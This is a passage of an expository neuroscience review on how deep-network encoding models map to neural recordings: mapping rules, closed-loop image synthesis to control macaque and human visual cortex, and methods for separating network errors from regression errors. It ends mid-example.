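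A mapping can also use features from the wrong part of the image. A convolutional layer with 256 kinds of feature at each of 14 by 14 positions has 50,176 units. An ordinary regression on all these units has to estimate a site's receptive field by giving small weights to the positions outside it. Fitting one location and one set of 256 feature weights instead takes only 258 numbers, including the location's two coordinates. This greatly reduces the ambiguity, but an error in the location then affects the whole prediction.

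*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) used this second kind of mapping. To find out whether neurons with similar preferences are more likely to connect, the researchers built a digital twin of an estimated 75,909 neurons in one mouse from their responses to films. For each neuron, the model learned a location on the monitor and a set of feature weights.

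In separate experiments with other mice, Ding and colleagues compared these locations with receptive fields measured by flashing dots on the screen. The two correlated strongly, but the model's locations tended to lie closer to the centre of the monitor. The researchers suggest that the model's design may pull locations inwards, or that the model's locations may be more accurate, because the usual analysis of dot responses assumes that a neuron adds up its inputs linearly.

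They also presented the dots to the digital twin and analysed its responses as if it were a mouse. The resulting receptive fields closely matched the measured ones. The model can therefore respond to the right part of the image even when its location parameter is shifted, perhaps because each feature already draws on a wide area of the image. In that case, it is a mistake to read the parameter as the receptive field's location, but the predicted responses may still be accurate. The main findings about connections were the same with either estimate of location.

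If a model misplaces a neuron's receptive field, the error is hard to detect with photographs, because neighbouring parts of a scene tend to look alike. Suppose the model takes a feature's value from slightly to one side of the receptive field, and the values at the two places correlate at 0.9 across photographs. The model's predictions would then correlate with the neuron's responses at 0.9. With small isolated dots, the values at the two places may be unrelated, in which case the correlation would drop to 0.

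### Sites that pool many cells, and sites that change

Pooling the activity of several cells, as electrodes and voxels do, can introduce error because a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, so its response is not simply a weighted sum of the features. If every cell's response were such a sum, the pooled response would be one too, and pooling would do no harm.

Suppose an electrode records the summed activity of two neighbouring cells. One fires in proportion to a feature $z$ when $z$ is positive, the other fires in proportion to $-z$ when $z$ is negative, and each is otherwise silent. The recorded response is then the absolute value of $z$. If $z$ is positive in all the fitting images, a linear regression on $z$ learns a weight of 1 and predicts the site perfectly. In new images where $z$ is negative, the prediction falls as the response rises, so their correlation is −1. Fitting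 on both kinds of image would not fix the linear model, because the best weight would be 0 if positive and negative values were equally common.

Sites also change between recording days. Even a uniform rise or fall in responses can distort weights fitted to several days of data together. If an experimenter shows mostly faces on Monday and mostly landscapes on Tuesday, and the site happens to fire more on Monday, the regression will attribute the difference to the face features. Mixing the kinds of image on each day prevents this, but an electrode can still shift slightly overnight and pick up different cells. The old weights then describe a site that the experimenter is no longer recording.

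Current study designs only partly deal with changes between days. Ding and colleagues kept the main network fixed and fitted a separate mapping for each scan, which stops differences between scans from distorting the weights but leaves less data for each mapping. Prince, Wang and colleagues fitted their models one day and showed the monkeys images made from them the next. An overnight change could lower the measured control for every model, but it would not easily explain why images from one network worked better than those from another at the same sites. Neither study measured how much of its error came from changes between days, which is probably the least well quantified source of mapping error.

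### What each mapping rule assumes

The mapping rule determines any weights that the data do not settle. In the example of the 25 photographs, a fit without a penalty might give weights of 1 for outline and 3 for grain. Those may be the site's true weights, or the site may not respond to grain and the weight of 3 may come from noise.

The table compares three rules in both cases. Ridge regression here minimises the squared error plus the sum of the squared weights. Lasso regression minimises half the squared error plus the sum of the absolute weights, a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. In each pair of scores, the first is the correlation with the site's true responses on photographs, and the second is the correlation on images where grain varies as much as outline.

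| Rule | Fitted weights (outline, grain) | Scores if the site ignores grain | Scores if the site really has weights 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1, 3 | 0.96, 0.32 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Ridge | 0.96, 0.6 | 1.00, 0.85 | 0.97, 0.77 |
| Lasso | 0.96, 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.96, 0.32 |

Every score on photographs is at least 0.96. On the other images, lasso is perfect if the site does not respond to grain and poor if it does, while the fit without a penalty shows the reverse pattern. Ridge is never perfect and never very bad. A researcher who has only photographs cannot tell which rule is right for the site.

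#### Ridge regression

Ridge regression assumes that a site may respond to any weighted sum of the network's units, with positive or negative weights. This flexibility usually gives high scores, but it can make an unsuitable set of units look suitable. In *A Case for Sparse Positive Alignment of Neural Systems*, Prince, Conwell and colleagues (2024) predicted responses in the fusiform face area separately from the 100 most face-selective units and the 100 most scene-selective units in one layer of an AlexNet trained without labels. Under standard regression, the scene units predicted the area's responses as well as the face units did.

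Negative weights can make a network unit predict a recorded site's responses even when the two respond to different things. If a scene unit has an activation of 1 for a street and 0 for a face, and a face region responds in the opposite way, the formula "1 minus the scene unit" predicts the region's response to both pictures perfectly. But neither responds to a picture of a hammer, and the formula predicts a strong response in the face region. A set of photographs made up mostly of people and places would contain few pictures that reveal the mistake.

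Prince, Conwell and colleagues propose a measure of how far a regression has to bend the features to fit the brain, which they call tuning reorientation:

$$\Theta = \frac{\sum_j |w_j|\, d_j}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

Here $d_j$ is the cosine distance between unit $j$'s responses to the test images and the responses the model predicts for the site. A low value means that the model relies mainly on units that already respond as the site does. In 106 networks, the face and scene units again gave similar scores, but units that did not match a region's preference needed more reorientation. The measure needs no new recordings, so researchers can use it to choose between models that predict equally well.

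#### Sparse positive regression

A sparse positive mapping allows only positive weights and uses as few units as it can. It assumes that single network units have meaningful preferences and that a site should resemble the units that predict it. Prince, Conwell and colleagues defend using only positive weights by noting that many networks pass only positive activations from one layer to the next, so a negative weight may use information that the next layer cannot. With only positive weights, the scene units' score in the face area fell sharply, while the face units did about as well as before.

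The choice of mapping rule also changes what a model implies about the brain. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle used ridge regression and then sparse positive regression to predict the average response of one person's face area from a single AlexNet layer. The two models predicted responses to held-out images about equally well. The researchers then disabled the 1 per cent of units with the largest weights in each model and measured which of the 1,000 ImageNet categories the network could no longer recognise. The two patterns of damage correlated at only 0.149. The categories that suffered most under the sparse positive model included several whose pictures contained faces, such as trombones and balance beams, while those under the ridge model included container ships and poles. This comparison covers one region in one person, so it does not show how common the problem is.

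The positive rule cannot represent a site that a feature suppresses unless the network also contains a unit with the opposite preference. It also keeps noisy weights that are already positive, such as the grain weight of 3 in the example. Before fitting the regression, *Disentangling Superpositions* instead converts the features into a larger set of sparse, non-negative ones that each correspond to a recognisable concept. This model predicted responses in the story-listening data as well as conventional models did.

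#### One-to-one and soft matching

Matching rules go further and do not mix units. One-to-one matching pairs each unit with a single site so that paired responses are as similar as possible. It assumes that the preferences of individual cells recur across systems, and it requires both systems to have the same number of units.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, removed that requirement by letting a unit's match be split among several partners. If a network has $N_x$ units and a brain recording has $N_y$ sites, each unit has a total weight of $1/N_x$ and each site must receive a total of $1/N_y$. With two units and three sites, for example, the first unit's weight could be split into 1/3 for site A and 1/6 for site B, and the second's into 1/6 for site B and 1/3 for site C. The score is the largest average correlation that any such split achieves.

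Soft matching limits each unit's total share of matches. Under a simpler rule, every unit takes its best partner, and many units can take the same one. Khosla and Williams show the problem with two small networks that have nothing in common. A third, larger network contains the preferences of both, so each small network matches it perfectly. By that rule, a large enough layer would resemble almost anything. With soft matching, they found that the preferences of individual units recurred above chance in the deep layers of both artificial and biological networks. The method is stricter but less accurate, and it works poorly for pooled recordings because a voxel that sums thousands of cells has no single counterpart.

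#### The inter-animal transform class

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* that researchers should not choose the mapping rule by intuition. Even two animals of the same species differ cell by cell, so mapping one brain to another requires some remixing of responses. The inter-animal transform class is the strictest set of functions that maps responses in a given brain area from one animal to another as accurately as possible. A model should match an animal under these same functions, in both directions, as another animal would.

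The team tested candidate rules in three populations. One consisted of copies of an AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Ridge regression between the same layers of two copies was only moderately accurate. The copies were much more alike before each layer applied its activation function, the step that turns a unit's summed input into its output. This led to a rule called the Zippering Transform, which undoes the activation function, applies a linear mapping, and applies the function again:

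$$\hat{y} = f\big(W f^{-1}(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ denotes the responses of one copy, $\hat{y}$ the predicted responses of the other, $W$ the fitted weights and $f$ the activation function. Zippering was substantially more accurate than ridge regression, and a seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns was only slightly more accurate than Zippering. Zippering is the better estimate of the transform class because it nearly matches the network's accuracy with a far more restricted set of functions.

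A good mapping rule should also distinguish brain areas. Thobani and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is the average dissimilarity between responses from the same area in different subjects and $b$ is the average dissimilarity between different areas. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A very strict rule that fits poorly everywhere might raise these values to 0.7 and 0.8, which would lower the score to about 0.13. A stricter rule can therefore be worse at distinguishing areas, because it makes even the same area look different across subjects. Soft matching had this problem in all three populations.

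In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate form of Zippering again predicted one animal from others better than linear regression did. In human fMRI, it did no better than ridge regression, the best rule there. Thobani and colleagues suggest that fMRI may be too coarse to reveal the effect of the activation function. If so, this would be an effect of pooling. Sparse regressions lost accuracy and the ability to separate areas in the human data, with or without restricting weights to be positive. This suggests that sparse positive weights are too strict as a general rule for mapping between brains. It does not contradict the results for the face area, where Prince, Conwell and colleagues had selected units with the right preference in advance.

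Linear regression from models to human visual cortex gave networks of different designs similar scores, whereas regression from the brain to the models separated them strongly. Recording only some of the neurons could make the brain-to-model fit look worse than it is, a problem Thobani and colleagues leave for later work.

The estimate of the transform class has limits. Networks that differ only in their random seeds may not vary in the same ways as animals do, and the mouse experiment used only 118 stimuli to fit and test the mappings. The human data came entirely from photographs of natural scenes, so a mapping between two people can have the same hidden errors as a mapping from a network, in directions where the photographs produce little variation. The rule that works best between people on photographs may therefore not be the one that transfers best to other images.

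## Can a model that predicts a neuron also drive it?

A model can give a feature the wrong weight and still predict responses to photographs well if that feature barely varies across them. Researchers can test for such errors by using the model to generate images with extreme predicted responses, because the search for these images changes the features with the largest weights most, whether or not those weights are correct. Neuroscientists call this closed-loop testing, and it usually takes two recording sessions. In the first, the experimenter records a site's responses to photographs. Overnight, the team fits an encoding model and searches for images that the model predicts will raise or lower the site's activity. The next day, the experimenter shows the animal these images and compares the measured activity with the predictions.

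A model that uses roundness to predict the responses of a face-responsive site would do well on photographs in which most round things are faces. But a search for images that excite this model would produce increasingly round shapes, and the site would hardly respond to them.

### Pushing V4 beyond its usual range

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo ran an influential early version of the experiment in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019). It produced the abstract V4 patterns that Ren and Bashivan later reused. Some of these images were meant to drive one site beyond its highest response to any of the natural images. Others were meant to excite one site while keeping the rest quiet, which is harder because neighbouring sites have overlapping receptive fields and so respond to some of the same parts of the image.

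The synthetic images drove 68 per cent of the sites above their natural maximum, and 76 per cent of the attempts to single out one site succeeded. Each figure would have been about 1 per cent by chance. The models predicted responses to these images less well than responses to natural ones, accounting for 54 per cent of the explainable variance instead of 89 per cent, a ratio of 0.61. Ren and Bashivan found a larger loss, with a typical ratio of 0.39, but they fitted their own models and did not correct for noise.

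A model can therefore drive a site without predicting its responses accurately. To exceed the natural maximum, an image only has to contain a lot of whatever excites the site, even if the response is far from the predicted value. Bashivan and colleagues suggested that more accurate models would give more accurate control. If control depends only on accuracy on natural images, two networks that predict a site equally well should control it equally well.

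### Changing a photograph by degrees

Prince, Wang and colleagues tested this with two versions of ResNet-50, one standard and one adversarially trained. They recorded from face patches in IT in two macaques and used each network to fit a model of each site's responses to 800 photographs. At many sites, the two models explained nearly the same share of the variance in responses to held-out photographs. They then chose the five most reliable sites for the control test.

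To make the test images, they used feature accentuation, which alters a seed photograph to strengthen or weaken the features a model uses. The method needs to know how the prediction would change if each pixel changed slightly. Because the mapping is a weighted sum, this is

$$\nabla \hat{y}(x) = \sum_j w_j \nabla z_j(x)$$

where $\nabla z_j(x)$ is the pattern of pixel changes that raises feature $j$ fastest. Adding a little of the combined pattern to the photograph raises the prediction, and subtracting it lowers the prediction. A computer repeats the step on the altered photograph until the prediction reaches a chosen level.

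The invented site has weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1, and its predicted response to a seed photograph with feature values of 2, 1 and 3 is 1.8. If the pixels could move each feature independently, the most efficient way to raise the prediction would be to change each feature in proportion to its weight. One such step gives feature values of 2.8, 0.5 and 3.1 and a prediction of 2.7. In a real network, the features share pixels, and the pixel pattern for each feature depends on every layer below it. The altered images therefore test both the regression weights and how the network computes its features.

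McNeal and Ratan Murty use the same gradient to search for invisible perturbations, but they look for the largest effect within a fixed limit on the pixel changes. Feature accentuation targets a particular response and changes the picture as much as needed.

For each site and network, Prince, Wang and colleagues made 11 versions of each of ten seed photographs, 110 images in all, with predicted responses ranging from below to above the seed's own. The monkey saw them the next day. For each seed, they correlated the 11 intended response levels with the measured responses, then averaged the correlations over the seeds. The table shows the mean over five sites in each monkey, with the standard deviation across sites in brackets.

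| | Images from the robust network | Images from the standard network |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 (0.055) | 0.470 (0.116) |
| Second monkey | 0.711 (0.123) | 0.308 (0.189) |

Squaring the averages gives a rough idea of the gap. In the first monkey, the intended level explains nearly three quarters of the variation in responses to a robust-network sweep and about a fifth for a standard-network sweep. In the second monkey, it explains about half for the robust network and about a tenth for the standard one.

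The two sets of images also looked different. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier abstract on the experiment, describes the robust network's images as strengthening whole contours, such as face-like curves, and the standard network's as mostly altering textures, such as fur-like patterns. This description comes from looking at the images, not from measuring their content. Hair and fur often accompany faces in photographs, so a regression on the standard network's features could predict a face site's responses from those textures.

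The comparison covers only ten sites, all in face patches and all chosen for reliability. Choosing reliable sites shouldn't favour either network, but the robust network's advantage might be smaller at sites that respond to something other than faces. In the second monkey, the spread is large enough that some sites may not clearly favour the robust network.

A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If the target rates are 2, 6 and 10 spikes per second and the site fires at 5.0, 5.2 and 5.4, the correlation is 1, although the firing rate changed by only a twentieth of the intended amount. The scores show that responses to the robust network's images were in the same order as their targets, but not how close they came to those targets.

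The size of the changes to the images could matter too. Robust networks generally need larger changes to shift their predictions, so their images may have differed more from the seeds, which may be partly why the neurons followed the predictions. Prince, Wang and colleagues do not report the size of the pixel changes. The standard network's predictions were still wrong for the images the monkeys saw, but larger changes in the same direction might have worked.

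### Images on which two models disagree

The sweeps test each network only on its own images, and one set may be harder to predict than the other. Controversial stimuli avoid this problem. They are images for which one model predicts strong firing and the other predicts suppression, so the same recording tests both models.

To see how such images work, suppose again that a site responds to outline and ignores grain. One model has learned the correct weights, 1 for outline and 0 for grain, and another has weights of 1 and 3.

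| Change to the image | Prediction with weights 1 and 3 | Prediction with weights 1 and 0 | Change in the site's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline down by 1, grain up by 1 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Outline up by 1, grain down by 1 | −2 | +1 | +1 |

The two models would be hard to tell apart on photographs, but here they disagree about the direction of the response.

Prince, Wang and colleagues made such images from the two ResNet-50s. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses, and the result held in the second monkey. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reports that images suppressed the neurons when the robust model predicted suppression and the standard model predicted excitation, and excited them when the predictions were reversed. If both models had been wrong in unrelated ways, the neurons might have shown no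 consistent change.

Wang concludes that the two models share the features needed to predict responses to photographs, that the features found only in the robust model are more like the brain's, and that those found only in the standard model are more often spurious. The evidence is stronger for the third claim than for the second. In the example, the model with the correct weights has no feature of its own, yet it predicts the responses to both images correctly. The site's response falls because the image lowers outline, a feature that both models use. The recordings could therefore be explained by the robust model having extra features that IT uses, or only by its lacking some misleading ones. An image that changed only the features unique to the robust model would distinguish the two explanations.

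Wang adds in a talk that the team fitted the mappings with ridge and lasso regression, after reducing the features to their principal components, and that every combination predicted held-out photographs about equally well. Lasso can remove a noisy weight entirely, so it might have improved the standard network's control of neurons. But Wang does not report control separately for the two kinds of regression, so it is unclear how much of the failure a different mapping could fix.

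### Ten networks in five monkeys

The difference between two versions of one network could be specific to that network. Wang (2025), an abstract in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* for the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting, describes a larger experiment with ten pre-trained networks and five macaques. The networks included AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers, and some were adversarially trained. The researchers recorded from V3 (an area between V2 and V4), V4 and the front part of IT while showing about 1,000 photographs in rapid succession. They fitted ridge regressions overnight and picked the best-predicting layer for each site. For the most reliable sites, each model then generated images from ten seeds at 11 target response levels, ranging from below the site's responses to photographs to above them.

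Apart from AlexNet, most of the models predicted the neurons' responses to held-out photographs about equally well, but the images they produced differed a great deal. The adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer consistently produced images that moved the neurons' activity as intended. At some sites the correlation between target and response exceeded 0.8. These two models' images looked more like shapes, while the other networks' images looked more like textures.

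A vision transformer processes images very differently from a ResNet, so the benefit seems to come from adversarial training rather than from one architecture. The wider range of brain areas also makes it less likely that the original result depended on face patches. But the 0.8 is for the best sites, and the abstract gives no averages for each network or area. V4 sites may have been much easier or harder to control than IT sites.

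Experiments of this kind produced the three findings that Wang and colleagues built their regression theory to explain.

A model that predicts a neuron's responses well may still fail to control them, contrary to the simplest reading of the 2019 suggestion. More accurate models may give better control on average, but accuracy on photographs does not show which of several accurate models to use.

The models that fail tend to add fine detail, which is less effective at driving the neurons. This fits the digital twins of mouse cortex, whose predictions went wrong on sharpened photographs. One possible explanation is that the neurons register the detail but give it little weight, in which case the regression has learned the wrong weights. Another is that the detail is too fine for the animal to resolve in the part of the visual field where the neuron responds. Standard networks process the whole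 picture at the same sharpness, while a monkey's acuity falls off quickly away from the centre of gaze, so a model might respond strongly to a pattern that the animal barely sees. Blurring each image to match the animal's acuity before it enters the network would help distinguish these explanations.

Some models that cannot make effective images can still predict which of another model's images will work, as the model with weights of 1 and 3 could. A researcher can therefore make candidate images with one model, screen them with several others, and keep only the images for which the models' predictions agree. This also means that a model's score on synthetic images depends on which model made them.

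Wang and colleagues give no figures for the fine detail and do not say how many of the failing models could judge another model's images. Some could, which shows that making effective images and recognising them are separate abilities, but not that models often have one without the other.

### What an image generator contributes

The searches described so far changed the picture directly. Many researchers instead use a generator, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The search adjusts those numbers, so it can find only pictures that the generator can make.

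This restriction can make a flawed model effective. In the outline and grain example, grain has a hundredth of outline's variance across photographs. A search that keeps changes in proportion to natural variation multiplies each weight by its feature's variance, so the model with weights of 1 and 3 would raise outline by 1 and grain by only 0.03. It would predict a rise of 1.09 in the site's response, compared with 10 without the restriction. The actual rise would be 1 in both cases.

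The restriction is useful to an experimenter who wants to excite a neuron, but it hides the errors that a model comparison is meant to find. A generator can also add content that did not come from the encoding model. If the model predicts a strong response to a pale oval, a generator trained on photographs may produce a complete face, and the site's strong response would then be due more to the generator than to the model. Prince, Wang and colleagues avoided generators so that the images would depend only on the encoding model.

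Human experiments show that both approaches can work. BrainDiVE uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps, and steers each step with an fMRI encoding model. According to an abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* (2026), researchers showed its images to 12 people who had not contributed data to the model. The images drove the intended regions and produced higher category selectivity than natural images did.

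Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, succeeded without a generator. They took activations from many layers of Inception V3, an image classifier, reduced them to about 78,000 features, and used ridge regression on these features to predict fMRI responses to film clips. They then started with random noise and adjusted the image over 2,500 steps to raise the average predicted response of one of five regions: V3, FFA, EBA, LO (an object-selective area) and RSC (a scene-selective area).

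In both people they tested, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to those made for other regions. The difference was significant in three regions in one person and in one region in the other. When they made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others, V3, FFA and EBA again responded significantly more to their own images.

A standard network therefore drove human cortex, although standard networks did badly in the monkeys. The human test was easier. An image with eyes and mouths should excite a face region more than an image of streets does, even if many of the model's weights are wrong. Setting one recorded site to 11 graded levels requires a much more accurate model. A voxel or a whole region also averages over many cells, so errors that matter for one neuron may cancel. Shinkle and Lescroart used no generator, but they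 did restrict the search by adjusting the strengths of coarse and fine patterns rather than individual pixels. They also randomly altered the image during the search, which makes it harder for a fragile pattern to survive.

Neither human study compares equally accurate networks, so neither shows whether a robust network would have done better. Prince, Park and colleagues (2024) had applied feature accentuation to human encoding models, but reported predicted effects rather than measured ones.

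#### Letting the neurons guide the search

A generator's influence is easiest to see when there is no encoding model. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal Tuning Aligns Dynamically with Object- and Texture Manifolds across the Visual Hierarchy*, used the responses of neurons in macaque V1, V4 and the rear part of IT to guide two image generators: BigGAN, which makes realistic pictures of objects, and DeePSim, which is better at textures and fragments. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity and gaze behavior* explains why a generator of the second kind is so flexible. The generator learned to turn an image classifier's activations back into pictures, and when given other inputs it produces combinations of contours, spots and colours that resemble no particular object.

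Each day the researchers picked one responsive unit and ran both searches at once, mixing the two sets of images so that changes in the recording or the animal's state would affect both equally. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a 150-millisecond gap. The image's score was the unit's firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds, and a search algorithm used the scores to propose the next batch.

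V1 and V4 aligned more strongly with the texture-based generator. In the rear part of IT, many neurons responded equally well to the best images from both generators, apparently because the two sets of images shared local patterns rather than whole objects. Alignment with objects emerged later in the neurons' responses.

A V4 site may therefore respond weakly to an image from an object generator because the generator cannot make what the site prefers, even when the encoding model is accurate. Timing also matters because object preferences appear later in the response, while most encoding models predict a single average response for each image. A model fitted to a short early window might therefore lead to different images for the same neuron than one fitted to a longer window.

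### Are extreme images a fair test?

Monkeys never see these synthetic images outside a laboratory, so whether a model of natural vision should be expected to handle them depends partly on what the model is for. Grujičić and Illari, philosophers of science, judge measures of similarity between networks and brains separately for prediction, control and causal explanation. If a researcher only wants to predict responses to ordinary photographs, failure on synthetic images does not matter. But researchers use a digital twin to search for neurons' preferred images, so its errors on those images matter directly.

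Feature accentuation starts from photographs, and some of its target levels lie within the range of responses that photographs evoke. A model that misses these moderate targets has learned the wrong direction, whereas missing only the highest ones may be a result of extrapolating too far. Scoring targets inside and outside the natural range separately would distinguish these cases, but the published summaries pool all 11 levels.

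Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used a model to design small changes to natural images that would shift the activity of chosen IT sites in macaques. The measured shifts agreed with the predicted ones and were concentrated at the chosen sites. This makes it hard to attribute other models' failures to IT neurons being generally impossible to control with small changes to natural images.

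*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) reports experiments that aimed adversarial changes directly at the activity of neurons in monkeys. The neurons were about as easily disturbed as the units of adversarially trained networks, which weakens the assumption that cortex is far more stable than any network. Robust networks might therefore make good controllers partly because their sensitivity to small changes would already match that of neurons. But two systems can be equally sensitive and still respond to different changes, so the control experiments remain necessary.

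Another way to avoid artificial images is to choose photographs from a large collection. *Modulating human brain responses via optimal natural image selection and synthetic image generation* (2023) did this for human fMRI. Photographs that an encoding model predicted would strongly excite a region evoked larger responses than photographs predicted to evoke an average response. As Bashivan and colleagues had expected, the gain was larger where the model was more accurate. This is unsurprising, because the selected photographs vary along the same directions as those used for fitting. The method is a fair test of whether a model can find images in a collection that strongly excite a region, but it does not reveal most of the hidden errors.

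A fair synthetic test also needs control images that differ from the starting image as much as the model's images do, but in directions that no model chose. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used this control in mouse V1. For each neuron, the researchers used a model to find the most exciting image, then found other images that the model predicted would excite the neuron almost as much. They also altered the most exciting image in random directions, keeping these versions closer to it, pixel for pixel, than any of the model's alternatives. The random versions evoked only 55 per cent of the response that the alternatives did. The model had therefore found directions that preserved the neuron's response, since closeness to the most exciting image could not explain the difference.

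Prince, Wang and colleagues instead used the second network as their control. This comparison shows that the robust model's images worked better than the standard model's, but not how much either improved on an arbitrary change of the same size. A baseline of random changes would make the standard network's correlations of 0.470 and 0.308 easier to interpret. They might reflect a partly correct encoding axis, or something simpler, such as a steady change in contrast along each sweep, which could produce a graded response in many neurons whatever the model had learned about faces.

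## How can an error in the network be told from an error in the mapping?

When an encoding model fails on new images, the score alone does not show whether the network lacked a feature or the regression gave it the wrong weight. A missing feature requires a better network, while a wrong weight requires better recordings or a better regression. Researchers can separate the two by changing either the network or the regression while keeping the other fixed, by fitting the regression to the new images, or by replacing the brain or the network with a system they know more about. They can also use model metamers, which need no regression.

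### Changing the network

The most common comparison fits many networks to the same recordings with the same regression rule. The differences between networks grow on unfamiliar images, whereas all the models would lose about the same amount if the network had no effect on transfer. The scores of Ren and Bashivan's 38 networks spanned a range of 0.16 on natural images and 0.26 on synthetic ones. The control experiments in monkeys follow the same design, and networks that predicted responses to photographs equally well also behaved very differently in them.

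Ren and Bashivan also compared predictions image by image. For each V4 site, they picked five models whose scores differed by no more than 2 per cent and correlated the models' predictions. The correlations varied widely, so models with nearly the same score can be wrong about different images. Combining several models' predictions was more accurate than using a single model. The recordings were the same for every model, so noise in them cannot fully explain errors that differ between models. But those errors could still come from the features or the weights.

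Changing the network can also change the mapping error, even when the regression rule stays the same. Suppose two networks both have the outline and grain features, and outline has a variance of 1 across photographs in both. Grain has a variance of 0.01 in the first network and 1 in the second, where its values are ten times as large. With 100 photographs and a ridge penalty of 10, the regression recovers on average 91 per cent of a site's true outline weight in either network, but it recovers 9 per cent of the grain weight in the first network and 91 per cent in the second. If the site responds to grain, the second network will transfer much better to grainy images, although both networks contain the same information. Rescaling the features to equal variance would remove this difference, but networks also differ in how their features correlate, which affects the weights too.

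If every network instead loses about the same amount, the cause is no clearer. The regression could be at fault, or networks trained on the same million photographs could all lack the same feature.

One refinement is to vary how familiar the new images are to the network. Madan and colleagues propose testing images that probably lie outside the networks' own training data, such as digitally corrupted photographs or images evolved to excite neurons. An experimenter could also compare two copies of a network, one trained with sketches and one without, after fitting both regressions to photographs only. Sketches would be new to both regressions but to only one of the networks. If the copy trained with sketches lost less accuracy in predicting neural responses to them, its training would be the likely reason.

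### Changing the mapping rule

The reverse comparison keeps the network's features and changes the regression. If a different linear rule restores much of the lost accuracy, the network must already have had the features that rule needed.

So far, changing the mapping rule has recovered little of the lost accuracy. Choosing a layer for each V4 site instead of one for the whole area barely helped on synthetic images. Gifford and colleagues found the loss whether they used linear regression on a layer's first 250 principal components or ridge regression on the whole layer. Neither method transferred better for every layer of AlexNet.

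This is only weak evidence against the networks, because all the rules were fitted to the same photographs, and each relies on its own assumptions where the photographs don't determine the answer. A rule may transfer well only because its assumptions happen to suit the site.

A large nonlinear mapping could itself build a feature the network lacks out of simpler ones, and the improved fit would look like evidence that the network had the feature. A simple check is to run the same mapping on the raw pixels or on an untrained network. If it predicts brain responses equally well from those, the fit is not evidence that the trained network has the feature.

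### Refitting on the new images

According to *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024), if a model fitted to responses within one category of images also predicts responses to images outside it, researchers can infer that features present in both sets drive those responses. This inference is reasonable but can be wrong, because a model that relies on the wrong feature can also transfer if that feature accompanies the right one in both sets.

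When a model does not transfer to new images, the most direct test is to refit the regression on some of those images and test it on the rest. If it predicts well, the network has features that track the site's responses to these images, so the error was in the old regression weights. If it predicts poorly, the network lacks those features, provided there were enough images to fit the weights.

Published refits of this kind are rare. Madan and colleagues fitted their regressions only on the original images, as did Gifford and colleagues in their tests on artificial images. Yuan and colleagues came close to a refit with their models of face neurons, which predicted responses to a category of images much better when the regression had included other images from that category. The clearest case is Ren and Bashivan's reversed fit on synthetic images, which tested whether the network has the right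 features but natural images are too uniform for the regression to find the right combination. The result is consistent with that explanation, but a network that lacked the features could also have produced it.

The main obstacle is often the small size of the new image set. Gifford and colleagues' artificial set has 284 images. If a researcher held back a fifth of them for testing, 227 would remain to fit the weights of 250 principal components. A low score after such a refit could easily result from too little data. To check this, the researcher can fit a second regression on only 227 photographs and test it on other photographs. If that score is also low, the refit provides little evidence that the network is missing features. Wang and colleagues' regression theory leads to the same caution.

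A second problem with the same set is that its images come in 71 groups of four, each of a single type, such as one kind of spiral grating with stripes of one width. A random split would usually put images from the same group in both the training and test sets, and the regression could then do well by learning the response to each group. Keeping whole groups together avoids this but makes the test harder.

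### Splitting a loss into two parts

With enough data, refitting gives more than a yes or no. Write $y$ for a site's response to a new image with the noise averaged away, $z$ for the network's features, $\hat{w}$ for the weights fitted on photographs, and $w^*$ for the weights that would predict the new images best. Then the average squared error on the new images is

$$\overline{(y-\hat{w}\cdot z)^2} = \overline{(y-w^*\cdot z)^2} + \overline{\big((w^*-\hat{w})\cdot z\big)^2}$$

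where the bar means an average over images and the features include a constant. The first term on the right is the error that remains with the best possible weights, so it belongs to the network. The second is the extra error from having the wrong weights, so it belongs to the mapping. The two add up exactly because the errors that the best weights leave behind are uncorrelated with every feature. If they were correlated with one, changing its weight would reduce the error, and the weights would not have been the best.

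Suppose a site's responses have a variance of 100 both on photographs and on a set of new images. A model fitted on a limited number of photographs has an average squared error of 25 on other photographs and 70 on the new images. The researcher then refits the weights with more and more images of each kind until the error stops falling, at 20 for photographs and 40 for the new images.

| | Photographs | New images | Rise |
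|---|---|---|---|
| Error with the best weights for those images | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Extra error from the original weights | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Total | 25 | 70 | 45 |

On these numbers, the mapping accounts for 25 of the 45 points of extra error and the network for the other 20.

Squared errors split in this way, but squared correlations do not. If every fitted weight were twice the right size, the squared error would be large but the correlation would not change. A researcher who wants to divide up a loss should therefore work with errors and convert to scores at the end.

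The more serious limit is that a flaw in the network often produces wrong weights, so the two rows may not represent separate faults, even though they always add up to the total. Suppose that, for the same face site, the network has a roundness feature but no face feature. The site's response and the roundness feature each have a variance of 1. In the photographs, faces are round and most other things are not, so the response and the feature correlate at 0.9. In the new images, which are cartoons, robots have square faces and the plates and wheels are round, so the correlation is −0.9.

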